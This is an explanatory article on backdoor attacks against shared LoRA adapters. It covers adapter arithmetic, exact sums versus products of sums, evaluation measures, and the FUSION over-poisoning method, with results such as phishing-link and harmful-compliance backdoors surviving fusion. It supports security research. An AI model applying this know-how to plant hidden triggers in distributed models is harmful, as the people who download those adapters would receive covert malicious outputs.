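# Adding a backdoor adapter to existing task adapters without retraining

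## Adapters, backdoors and the basic attack

A large language model writes text one fragment of a word at a time, using billions of numbers called weights to determine which fragment comes next. Some companies publish their models' weights, as Meta does with Llama and Alibaba does with Qwen. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further for a particular use, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Retraining all the weights takes expensive hardware, so many people instead train an adapter, a small file of changes applied on top of the published model, which is called the base model. People share adapters on public hubs such as Hugging Face, where strangers download them.

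That habit gives attackers a way to spread backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or topic, called the trigger. An attacker who wants backdoors in many useful adapters could train each one separately, but this is slow. Several research groups have studied a faster method, in which the attacker trains one adapter that carries only the backdoor, adds its numbers to those of other people's harmless adapters, and uploads the sums. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) described an early version. The attack works only if the combined adapter keeps enough of both the backdoor and the original adapter's usefulness. Published results range from nearly complete success to failure, depending on the models, the adapters and how they are added.

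### What an adapter changes

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer holds several large matrices of weights, and most of the computation consists of multiplying incoming numbers by these matrices. Ordinary further training may alter every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original matrix W alone and training a separate correction to it:

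W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. Every column of BA is a combination of the same r columns of B, so the adapter can change the output of that matrix in at most r independent directions. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is based on the guess that adapting a model to a new task needs few such directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose attention matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

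During training, the base model's weights stay fixed and only A and B change. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it would with no adapter. The software also multiplies BA by a constant, which sets how strongly the correction affects the model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the original. In general, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the adapter needs r(n_in + n_out) numbers where the full matrix has n_in × n_out, so at a given rank the relative saving grows with the size of the matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety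 Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts a typical adapter at about 10 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the model, which makes a stranger's adapter easy to try out.

Because the correction BA is added to W, a user can fold it in once and run the result at the original speed. The user can also subtract BA later and add another adapter instead. The format allows two corrections to be added at once, although the result depends on how they are added. BA corrects one particular set of base-model weights, so there is no reason to expect it to work on a different set.

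### Where adapters sit in a layer

A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions, using four matrices. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine how much each position draws on the others, the value matrix (V) supplies the content that moves between them, and the output matrix (O) carries the combined result back into the layer's main stream. The feed-forward part (FF) then processes each position separately. It has two matrices in the transformers that Hu and colleagues describe.

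The person training an adapter chooses which of these matrices it will change, called its target modules. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward ones for later work. Practice has since become more varied. In *LoRATK*, a later paper from much the same group as *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested adapters on QV, QK, QKV, QKVO, and QKVO plus FF. They found that the full set was the most common choice among shared adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with QV a distant second.

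The attack depends heavily on which modules each adapter targets. If a harmless adapter changes only Q and V, a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward matrices can be added without altering the harmless adapter's parameters. The two adapters change different model weights, but they still influence each other when the model runs because the output of one part of a layer feeds the next.

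### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, defines a backdoor as behavior tied to a condition, where the model produces the attacker's chosen output when the input meets the condition and behaves normally otherwise. Early triggers were single odd words. Researchers have since used long text templates, whole topics, cues that cross from one language to another, and numerical patterns that correspond to no written word. Li and colleagues therefore recommend thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions rather than one fixed string.

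In a mild example from *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu and colleagues gave an adapter a backdoor triggered by the topic "OpenAI". When asked about OpenAI, the model tended to mention Amazon, even when Amazon was irrelevant to the question. Someone who used the adapter only for programming help might never see this.

The usual way to create such behaviour is to poison the training data, which means that an attacker alters examples so that a model trained on them picks up a habit. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports experiments with a set of ordinary instructions in which 1 to 10 per cent of the answers mentioned McDonald's. These answers were fluent and still addressed the instruction, which makes the tampering hard to spot by reading. Models trained on the mixture also mentioned McDonald's in answers to new instructions. This is poisoning without a backdoor, because the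 brand name can appear without a trigger. For a backdoor, the altered answers must appear only where the trigger is present, with normal answers elsewhere.

Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, a more diffuse kind of damage. In drift, further training changes a model's general willingness to refuse harmful requests, or makes it refuse harmless ones, without a trigger. One attack can cause both, which complicates measurement because if a model has stopped refusing altogether, the backdoor will appear to succeed on every input that contains the trigger.

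### Three routes to a backdoored adapter

Suppose an attacker wants an adapter that answers medical questions well and also carries a backdoor. In the LoRATK paper, Liu and colleagues compare three ways to get one.

The most laborious method is to train a new adapter on a mix of medical questions and poisoned examples. The attacker needs the base model, a good medical dataset and a full training run. Good datasets are often hard to get because many people publish an adapter without its training data. Dong and colleagues therefore consider two kinds of attacker: those who have a suitable dataset of around ten thousand examples, and those who have only adapters published by others and some general instruction data unrelated to the task.

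An attacker without medical data can instead download an existing medical adapter and train it further on poisoned examples. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu and colleagues did this to a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B. Afterwards, 85 per cent of its answers to questions about OpenAI mentioned Amazon, up from none, and its score on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, fell only from 0.198 to 0.194. The base model alone scored 0.174, so the tampered adapter still improved its coding. But the training run backdoored only that adapter, and a medical adapter would need its own run.

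With fusion, the attacker trains a backdoor adapter once, on poisoned examples alone, and then adds it to whichever task adapters are available. Producing ten backdoored task adapters this way takes one training run and ten additions, while training on mixed data or further training existing adapters would take ten runs. Each addition is arithmetic on two small files and needs no training data for the task. The attacker still needs a separate backdoor adapter for each base model.

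Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, also add a poisoned adapter to a clean one, but they train a new poisoned adapter for each task adapter they attack instead of reusing one. This takes more training but gives them finer control over the result.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

These experiments assume an attacker with modest resources. In the LoRATK paper, Liu and colleagues give the attacker the base model, a shared task adapter that fits it, and a dataset for the intended backdoor. Chen and colleagues allow only the weights, configuration and task description that usually come with a published adapter, and none of its original training data. Dong and colleagues assume a consumer-grade graphics card, which can train an adapter but is too weak to retrain a whole model. I find these assumptions largely reasonable,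 since a hobbyist could meet them all.

The attacker does not see the user's questions, cannot change how the user's software generates text, and cannot make anyone download the file or type the trigger. Li and colleagues classify this as adapter distribution, separate from attacks in which someone adds bad examples to another party's training data or tampers with a model through a company's training service. The attacker has to rely on the adapter's appeal. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), people often use shared adapters after at most a quick sanity check. Such a check is likely to reveal that a medical adapter has become bad at medicine, but unlikely to include the trigger that would expose the backdoor.

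### Three measures, and why each one is needed

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger that produce that same output. Task accuracy is the score on a benchmark for the adapter's advertised use.

This literature emphasizes attack success rates, which can be very misleading on their own. When Liu and colleagues trained existing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adapters further on backdoor data, the average success rate was 99.83 per cent. But average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests was 41.28, compared with 87.53 for the original adapters and 70.38 for the base model with no adapter. The damage also varied widely between backdoors. Among adapters on Q and V, one that made the model comply with harmful requests left accuracy at 86.16, while one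 that made it insult the user lowered accuracy to 9.33. The same procedure on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with a different arrangement of triggers, lowered accuracy by less than one point on the same tests.

A backdoor can also fail by activating without its trigger, which the success rate alone doesn't reveal. Chen and colleagues trained a heavily poisoned chatbot adapter for comparison with their own method. Its backdoor, meant to produce negative descriptions of Joe Biden, activated on 85 per cent of inputs with the trigger and 74 per cent of inputs without it. The adapter's general text quality was 0.79, against 0.83 for the clean adapter, which would have given little warning of the problem. But the backdoor depended so little on its trigger that ordinary use would soon expose it.

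The opposite omission, leaving out the attack success rate, is less tempting but just as bad. An adapter with high task accuracy and no false triggers may hide its backdoor well, or the attack may have failed, because a harmless adapter can produce the same results.

Papers measure false trigger rates and task accuracy differently, so comparing their figures requires care. Chen and colleagues compute their main false trigger rate on inputs that contain no trigger, whereas in the LoRATK paper Liu and colleagues test inputs that contain part of one. Partial triggers should be the harder test, because Chen and colleagues also tried imitation triggers and found that the less an imitation resembled the real one, the less often it set off the backdoor. Task accuracy can mean any of several things: the share of exactly correct answers, the share of programs that pass their tests, or a mark that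 another language model gives to medical advice.

Success rates also need to be compared with the model's behaviour without the backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that much of the apparent success of some subtle triggers did not come from the backdoor, and proposed reporting the difference between the poisoned model and a clean one. Li and colleagues re-tested fusion using a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, and measured success rates of 95 to 96 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 90 to 91 per cent on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before the attack, the Llama model had refused at most 2 per cent of the harmful test requests, so the backdoor could change very little. The Qwen model had refused 98 to 99 per cent before the attack and refused only 9 to 10 per cent afterwards, which is much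 stronger evidence that the attack works, despite the lower success rate.

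## The arithmetic of adding two adapters

Papers that combine adapters often describe the step as a "linear" merge, but they use that phrase for two different calculations. Call the task adapter's matrices B₁ and A₁, and the backdoor adapter's matrices B₂ and A₂. One calculation works out each adapter's full update and adds both to the base model:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The other adds the small matrices first and multiplies the totals:

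W′ = W + (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The first result is the exact sum of the two updates. The second, the product of sums, also contains two cross-terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. Each cross-term multiplies a matrix from one adapter by a matrix from the other, and nobody trained those pairs together.

The names for these operations vary between sources. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the product of sums "fusion" and the exact sum an "ensemble", while *LoRA Merging with SVD* calls them direct and multiplied merging, respectively. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, which introduces the merging options in the widely used adapter library PEFT, uses "linear" for the product of sums.

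The attack papers have the same problem. *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* gives the formula for a product of sums. The formula in the LoRATK paper also combines the small matrices first, but Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used PEFT's concatenation option instead, which gives the exact sum, to make the merging accurate. The two papers therefore have similar formulas but describe different operations, which matters when comparing their results.

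### Why mismatched halves matter

In an adapter of rank r, A turns the input into r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. During training, each column of B adjusts to the row of A that feeds it. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) points out that one adapter's B is not guaranteed to fit another adapter's A.

Even the order of the rows is arbitrary. Swapping the first two rows of A and the first two columns of B leaves the product BA unchanged, so two adapters can behave identically while storing their numbers in different orders. The order affects the product of sums but not the exact sum.

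Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO*, tested this on Llama-2-7B by averaging task adapters with shuffled copies of themselves. Since the two versions do exactly the same thing, a sound merge should change nothing. Average accuracy on seven language tests instead fell from 69.73 to 65.18. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, it fell from 77.25 to 60.44, although two of the seven scores rose slightly. The algebra explains the damage. If P is the shuffle, the averaged matrices multiply to

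½BA + ¼BPA + ¼BPᵀA

so half of the result is the original update and the other half comes from cross-terms.

### Joining the factors side by side

Storing the exact sum directly would turn a small file into a much larger one, because a full update is as large as the base matrix it modifies. The usual solution is to stack A₁ on top of A₂ to make a taller matrix A′, and to place B₁ beside B₂ to make a wider matrix B′.

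The product B′A′ is the first column of B′ times the first row of A′, plus the second column times the second row, and so on. The columns from B₁ multiply only the rows from A₁, and the columns from B₂ multiply only the rows from A₂, so B′A′ is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Joining adapters this way adds their ranks, so two adapters of rank 16 become one of rank 32, which is twice the size of either original but still tiny beside the full matrix. The two ranks can differ, whereas adding the factors directly requires matrices of the same shape. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which joins adapters for an image model this way, checked three layers against the weighted sum of the original updates and found a maximum difference of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible.

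Software can then shrink the joined adapter with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the closest matrix of a chosen lower rank. *LoRA Merging with SVD* recommends this to get most of the benefit of the exact sum in a small file. But the result is only an approximation unless the two updates fit within the lower rank.

### A two-dimensional example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the difference. Let input 1 stand for ordinary text and input 2 for the trigger. Output 1 is the task answer and output 2 is the backdoor response. Ignore the base weights, and give both adapters rank one:

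- Task adapter: A₁ = (1, 0) and B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, which copies input 1 to output 1.
- Backdoor adapter: A₂ = (0, 1) and B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ, which copies input 2 to output 2.

The superscript ᵀ marks a column vector. The exact sum keeps the task and the backdoor separate, because each output depends only on its own input. In the product of sums, both totals are (1, 1), so each output equals input 1 plus input 2. Ordinary text therefore activates the backdoor at full strength through the cross-term B₂A₁, which would raise the false trigger rate. The trigger also changes the task answer through B₁A₂, which could lower task accuracy on inputs containing the trigger.

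The table also includes a less tidy backdoor adapter, explained below.

| Input | Exact sum | Product of sums | Exact sum, tilted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.6) |
| Trigger alone (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| Both (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1.4) |

Whether cross-terms cause harm is partly luck. Reversing the signs of both A₂ and B₂ doesn't change how the backdoor adapter behaves by itself, because the two minus signs cancel. But the product of sums now turns ordinary text into (1, −1), so the cross-term suppresses the backdoor instead of setting it off. If the product of sums works for one pair of adapters, that is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

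The exact sum avoids all this, but the backdoor can still respond to ordinary text. Real features rarely line up as neatly as input 1 and input 2. Suppose the backdoor adapter's input direction tilts to A₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that it responds mostly to the trigger and partly to ordinary text. In the exact sum, ordinary text produces a backdoor response of 0.6, three quarters as strong as the 0.8 from the trigger alone. The backdoor adapter would give the same 0.6 by itself, so addition did not create this leak.

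Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, give the general version. If h₁ is the internal representation of an input from the first task, the merged layer computes

(W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The task adapter's user wants the first part, and the second is a disturbance. Making A₂h₁ zero for every task input would remove the disturbance. However, Zhang and Zhou found that representations like h₁ in the language model RoBERTa-large typically had full rank, so in general no useful A₂ could map them all to zero. On the output side, *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes interference between two updates whose outputs point in similar directions, which would happen here if the backdoor adapter also changed output 1.

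### Merge weights

A merge weight sets how much of each adapter goes into the sum:

W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Halving both weights halves both effects. With the tilted backdoor, ordinary text then gives (0.5, 0.3) and the trigger alone gives (0, 0.4). Keeping the task adapter at full weight and reducing only w₂ shrinks the leak and the intended backdoor response in the same proportion, so ordinary text still produces three quarters of the backdoor response that the trigger does. In this one layer, no merge weight can make the backdoor more selective. Real models are less predictable, and the LoRATK experiments measured the effect on actual backdoors.

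Weighting the small matrices gives a different result, because halving both B and A multiplies their product by a quarter. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that for two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ, the weights become λ² and (1 − λ)² once the matrices are multiplied. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the guide to another adapter library, describes weighting the matrices as the default method. That library also rescales the weights by default so that they add up to one, so a user who asks for weights of 1 and 1 would get a half on every matrix and a quarter of each update.

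According to *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), PEFT's "linear" option multiplies each factor by the square root of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 halves the adapter's own update instead of quartering it. The merged update still includes the cross-terms.

| Method, with both merge weights at 0.5 | Share of each adapter's own update | Share of each cross-term |
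|---|---|---|
| Weight the full updates | 0.5 | None |
| Put the full weight on both factors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Put the square root on both factors | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unequal weights make the cross-terms larger relative to the update with the smaller weight. Multiplying both of the task adapter's factors by 0.7 and both of the backdoor adapter's factors by 0.3 scales the task update by 0.49 and the backdoor update by 0.09. Each cross-term is scaled by 0.21, more than twice as much as the backdoor update.

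Negative weights can cause a similar problem. A defender who knew the backdoor adapter might try to subtract it by giving it a weight of −1. If the software applies −1 to both B₂ and A₂, the signs cancel and the backdoor's update is added instead of subtracted. AdapterHub therefore offers an option that applies the minus sign only to B.

Joining the factors avoids all of these problems, as long as each adapter's weight is applied only once in the product. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) explains that multiplying every factor of N adapters by 1/√N before joining them gives the exact mean of the N updates.

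Adapters merged at equal weights can still have unequal influence, because a large update can overwhelm a small one. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, found that update sizes varied much more among adapters trained for different tasks than among fully retrained models, and that greater variation went with worse merges. A single weight per adapter also gives only coarse control, and one of the attacks sets the balance neuron by neuron instead.

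### Why adding weights does not add behaviour

The effects of two adapters add exactly only for a single matrix with a fixed input. A transformer has many non-linear steps, in which doubling the input doesn't double the output. The feed-forward part applies a non-linear function to each intermediate number, and attention turns its scores into shares that add up to one.

Suppose the next step in the toy model passes on only the part of output 2 above 0.7. With the tilted backdoor, ordinary text gives 0.6, so nothing gets through. The trigger gives 0.8, so 0.1 gets through. The leak is gone, and the backdoor looks perfectly selective. But halving the merge weights lowers the trigger's output to 0.4, so the backdoor has no effect even though half of its update is still there.

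The same step can also produce behaviour that neither adapter had alone. If two adapters each contribute 0.4 to output 2, neither passes the threshold alone, but together they contribute 0.8, and 0.1 gets through. Testing each adapter by itself would miss this.

Two adapters can interact even without a threshold. Attention scores come from multiplying queries by keys, so if one adapter changes Q and another changes K, the scores include a product of the two changes, even though no matrix contains both updates.

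For the same reason, putting the adapters in different modules removes the overlap within each matrix, cross-terms included, but not the interaction between layers. Suppose the task adapter adds T to an early matrix M, and the backdoor adapter adds D to a later matrix N. Leaving out the non-linear steps between them, an input x becomes

(N + D)(M + T)x = NMx + NTx + DMx + DTx

The last term, DTx, is the backdoor update applied to a change the task adapter made. This term was absent when the attacker trained the backdoor adapter on the base model alone.

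A small example shows how this could set off the backdoor. Let M leave its input unchanged, and let D respond only to the second feature. Ordinary text, represented as (1, 0), then produces no backdoor response. If the task adapter adds half of feature 1 to feature 2 as part of its task, the same text reaches the later matrix as (1, 0.5), and the backdoor responds with 0.5, even though neither adapter is faulty by itself. Whether such interactions matter in practice has to be tested empirically.

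### What fusing harmless adapters costs

Merging even harmless adapters lowers accuracy, so if a backdoored medical adapter scores five points below the original, the backdoor may not be the cause. The fairest comparison would be to the same medical adapter merged with a harmless adapter of similar size. Published results on ordinary merging give a rougher baseline.

Zhuang and colleagues report results for adapters on seven language tasks, using figures from Zhao and colleagues for adapters with standard training. Each separate adapter faced only its own test, while the merged adapter had to handle all seven. These are the averages over those seven tests:

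| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 69.73 | 81.76 |
| Weighted exact sum | 60.48 | 72.83 |
| Product of sums | 49.40 | 51.92 |

Even without cross-terms, merging lowered the average score by about nine points on both models. The product of sums lowered it by 20 points on the smaller model and 30 on the larger. The change varied widely by task. With the exact sum on Llama-2-7B, accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 77.46 to 45.89. Accuracy on RTE, a similar test, rose from 52.22 to 68.89, perhaps because the other adapters had learned something useful for it.

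Adding just two adapters would probably cause smaller losses than these. If seven adapters share the weight equally, the exact sum scales each update to one seventh. Averaging the factors scales each update to one forty-ninth and adds 42 cross-terms, so the poor results in the last row reflect dilution as well as interference. An attacker who adds one backdoor adapter at full weight avoids this dilution.

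The same caution applies to other large merges. Zhang and Zhou merged eight RoBERTa-large adapters by adding their full updates with a common weight, and the average score fell from 88.05 to 70.04. For T5-large, another language model, it fell from 86.38 to 52.96. When they trained the RoBERTa adapters to respond less to one another's data, the merged score rose to 76.59, which supports their view that overlapping inputs cause part of the loss.

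Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the merging operation more directly, using image models and eight tasks. On ViT-B/32, merging the full updates gave an average accuracy of 74.06, compared with 62.40 for merging the factors separately. The gap was smaller on the larger ViT-L/14, with accuracies of 79.80 and 75.73. Merging eight adapters produces 56 cross-terms, compared with two for a pair, so these gaps may also be larger than a backdoor attacker would see.

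A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the two-adapter case. They made two versions of one adapter, adding one row to A and one column to B in each and training these additions on a new task. The two versions averaged 86.71 on their own tasks. Averaging the additions lowered this to 55.49. Joining them side by side, which is the exact method, gave 81.31, still a loss of more than five points even though the adapters differed in only one unit of rank.

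The training method also affects how well adapters merge. CoTo, a method proposed by Zhuang and colleagues, randomly switches off the adapter in some layers early in training and gradually brings all of them back. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the seven-task average for the product of sums from 49.40 to 61.84, but slightly lowered the average for the exact sum.

In another test, they trained pairs of adapters for the same commonsense reasoning tasks from different random starting points, then averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged adapters had an accuracy of 39 per cent with ordinary training and 79 per cent with CoTo. An attacker who downloads someone else's adapter can't control how it was trained, so the same backdoor adapter may combine well with one download and badly with another for the same task.

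## FUSION: an over-poisoned adapter added to chat adapters

An exact sum keeps both adapters' updates intact, but the backdoor can still disappear from the combined model because the harmless adapter also changes how the model answers. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed FUSION to address this in *Unleashing Cheapfakes through Trojan Plugins of Large Language Models*. They train the backdoor adapter so strongly that it misbehaves even without its trigger, which they call over-poisoning, and they expect the harmless adapter to suppress the backdoor when the trigger is absent.

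That preprint dates from December 2023. The final version, *The Philosopher's Stone*, appeared in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference, with the same method and main results. Both versions also describe POLISHED, an attack in which a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples. POLISHED is for attackers who already have good training data, while FUSION is for those who don't.

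### A loss that counts only the target

During training, a language model predicts a sample answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability, and training adjusts the adapter's numbers to reduce it. In ordinary poisoning, the sample answer to a triggered question is a normal answer with the attacker's sentence added, and every token in the whole answer counts towards the loss.

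FUSION changes this rule for triggered questions only. Let x be the question, y the full sample answer, and t the attacker's sentence, called the target. The loss is

−Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) if x contains the trigger

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) if it does not

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the question and the tokens already written. The adapter learns to give the whole normal answer when the trigger is absent, but when the trigger is present, training rewards only the target and not the useful text that would have surrounded it.

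If the target takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token answer, ordinary training also computes the loss on the other 190, which are unrelated to the attack. FUSION drops those 190 from the loss, so the triggered examples train the adapter only to produce the target. Dong and colleagues report that this gives a strong backdoor in fewer training steps.

The formula also makes the target appear earlier in the answer, as the paper's examples show. In ordinary poisoning with the target at the end, the adapter learns to produce the target after a long normal answer, whereas in FUSION it learns to produce it straight after the question. Given a triggered question about how to build a PC, an ordinarily poisoned model listed the steps and then gave the attacker's link. A fused model gave the link after two introductory sentences and then continued with the steps. Its answer was still useful, although its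 backdoor adapter had never learned to answer a triggered question usefully. The useful content must have come from the base model, the harmless adapter, or what the backdoor adapter had learned from normal examples.

According to Dong and colleagues, the over-poisoned adapter has a strong backdoor but also produces malicious text for ordinary questions, because the normal training examples only partly teach it to keep the target out of ordinary answers. This happens more often as the poisoned share of the training data rises. They warn that the false trigger rate can exceed 90 per cent if all the examples are poisoned.

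### Why fusion might remove the excess

Dong and colleagues explain the method in terms of attention. They say the over-poisoned adapter creates very strong attention between the trigger and the target and almost none among other words, which training has barely touched. A weak link between ordinary words and the target causes the leak. The harmless adapter adds attention among ordinary words, and because attention shares add up to one, this leaves less for the target. On ordinary questions this removes the weak link, but the link from the trigger is strong enough to survive.

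FUSION adds the two adapters together without scaling either one down. The backdoor's weights therefore don't shrink, so the dilution has to come from competition in the non-linear steps.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how such competition could work. Suppose the model has two options, one leading to the target and one to a normal answer, and turns the difference between their scores into shares, as attention does. If the target option scores g higher than the normal one, its share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Suppose the harmless adapter always lowers g by 4.

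| Backdoor adapter | Input | Target's lead before fusion | Target's share | Lead after fusion | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-poisoned | With trigger | 9 | Over 99.9% | 5 | 99.3% |
| Over-poisoned | Ordinary | 1 | 73% | −3 | 5% |
| Ordinarily poisoned | With trigger | 3 | 95% | −1 | 27% |

Before fusion, the two backdoors look almost equally effective on triggered inputs because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. This ceiling hides the over-poisoned adapter's large surplus, which fusion uses up. The ordinarily poisoned adapter has little surplus, so its backdoor fails after fusion. The same arithmetic applies whether the competition is between attention scores or between candidates for the next token. A successful result would therefore fit either explanation, which is a reason for caution about the attention account.

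Dong and colleagues support their version with a sketch of coloured squares representing strong and weak attention, but they did not measure attention in the trained adapters. Their experiments show that fusion weakens ordinary backdoors and that finished FUSION adapters rarely activate falsely, both of which would follow from the account. A closer test would compare one over-poisoned adapter's false trigger rate before and after fusion, but their table of false activations covers only the finished attacks.

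The claim that attention between ordinary words stays close to zero is also hard to reconcile with the loss, unless training was very short. The second line of the formula trains the adapter on complete normal answers, and most of the examples in the main experiments were normal. The mixed-language answers described below suggest that the adapter did learn other behaviors from this data.

Later evidence from the LoRATK paper points to the feed-forward part of the layer instead. Liu and colleagues removed pieces from backdoor adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100 per cent as long as the feed-forward part remained, and fell to zero when they removed it. This makes attention a less obvious place to look for the backdoor, but it does not refute the attention account, since they trained those adapters differently and a change in one layer's feed-forward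 part alters what attention receives in the next.

### How much of the backdoor survived

The main experiment used Meta's original LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. For each size, Dong and colleagues added an over-poisoned adapter to four harmless adapters. Guanaco, Alpaca and LongForm are adapters trained to make the model follow instructions. Vicuna is a chatbot whose developers retrained all of LLaMA's weights, so its "adapter" is the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's.

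The trigger was an ordinary request for more information at the end of the user's message. The target was a sentence sending the reader to a made-up phishing address. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the address. The test set had 518 messages.

For comparison, they fused adapters with ordinary poisoning into the same chat adapters. On their own, the ordinarily poisoned adapters could reach success rates of nearly 100 per cent. The table gives success rates after fusion, in per cent, with the trigger and target at the end in both attacks and 30 per cent of the training examples poisoned.

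| Base model | Backdoor adapter | Guanaco | Vicuna | Alpaca | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA 7B | Over-poisoned | 97.68 | 79.92 | 99.81 | 98.65 |
| LLaMA 13B | Ordinary | 23.75 | 19.88 | 29.54 | 32.63 |
| LLaMA 13B | Over-poisoned | 89.58 | 95.95 | 99.61 | 99.42 |
| LLaMA 33B | Ordinary | 26.45 | 38.03 | 91.70 | 81.27 |
| LLaMA 33B | Over-poisoned | 99.61 | 99.81 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

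The over-poisoned adapter did better in all twelve combinations, usually by a wide margin. On the 7B model the ordinary backdoor almost disappeared, while the over-poisoned one worked at least 79.92 per cent of the time. The over-poisoned adapters had much less training at this level of poisoning, so longer training does not explain the difference. The result is good evidence that over-poisoning helps a backdoor survive, though the mechanism is still unknown.

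The ordinary backdoor worked much better on larger base models. Its average across the four partners was below 1 per cent at 7B, about 26 per cent at 13B and about 59 per cent at 33B. Dong and colleagues had already found the 7B model harder to backdoor even without fusion. They suspect that its earlier training fitted it more closely to its data, but leave the cause open. At 33B, an ordinary backdoor can survive fusion without any special loss, at least with Alpaca and LongForm.

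How well a backdoor works before fusion is a poor predictor of how well it works afterwards. Ordinary poisoning worked better on its own when Dong and colleagues put the trigger and target at the beginning instead of the end. After fusion with Guanaco, Vicuna or Alpaca, the beginning placement never did better than the end placement shown in the table, and it usually did much worse. On the 33B model with Alpaca, it gave 21.43 per cent, against 91.70 per cent for the end placement. With LongForm, however, the beginning was better at every model size. POLISHED adapters kept between 38 and 94 per cent in their better version, which puts them between ordinary poisoning and FUSION in most combinations.

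The paper defines the fusion step as a sum of weight changes and does not discuss cross-terms at length. Most of these combinations probably had none. The over-poisoned adapters had rank 8 and the Alpaca and LongForm adapters had rank 64, so their small matrices can't be added directly. Vicuna has no small matrices. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an over-poisoned adapter would perform if the small matrices were summed before being multiplied.

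### Where it fell short

FUSION's advantage was less consistent with fewer poisoned examples. Dong and colleagues tested poisoned shares of 1, 5, 10 and 30 per cent with Guanaco and Vicuna. On the 7B and 13B models, FUSION beat ordinary poisoning at the three lower shares. At 13B and 5 per cent, for instance, it raised the success rate from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. The ordinary adapter in this comparison was used alone, so no other adapter could weaken it.

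On the 33B model, FUSION clearly beat ordinary poisoning only at 1 per cent. At 5 and 10 per cent it was level or slightly behind. Dong and colleagues read the answers and found that the fused model often began the attacker's sentence but did not finish it. The opening words appeared in 96 and 93 per cent of answers, and the address in about 12 percentage points fewer. Ordinary poisoning showed no such gap, and they conclude that the model poisoned that way had memorised the whole sentence.

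A plausible reason is that the partner adapter competes with the backdoor at every token. The backdoor must outweigh it at every token to complete the sentence, including in the middle of an unusual web address, but at only a few tokens to start it. If so, fusion should damage long exact targets more than short ones or loose themes. Dong and colleagues did not test this.

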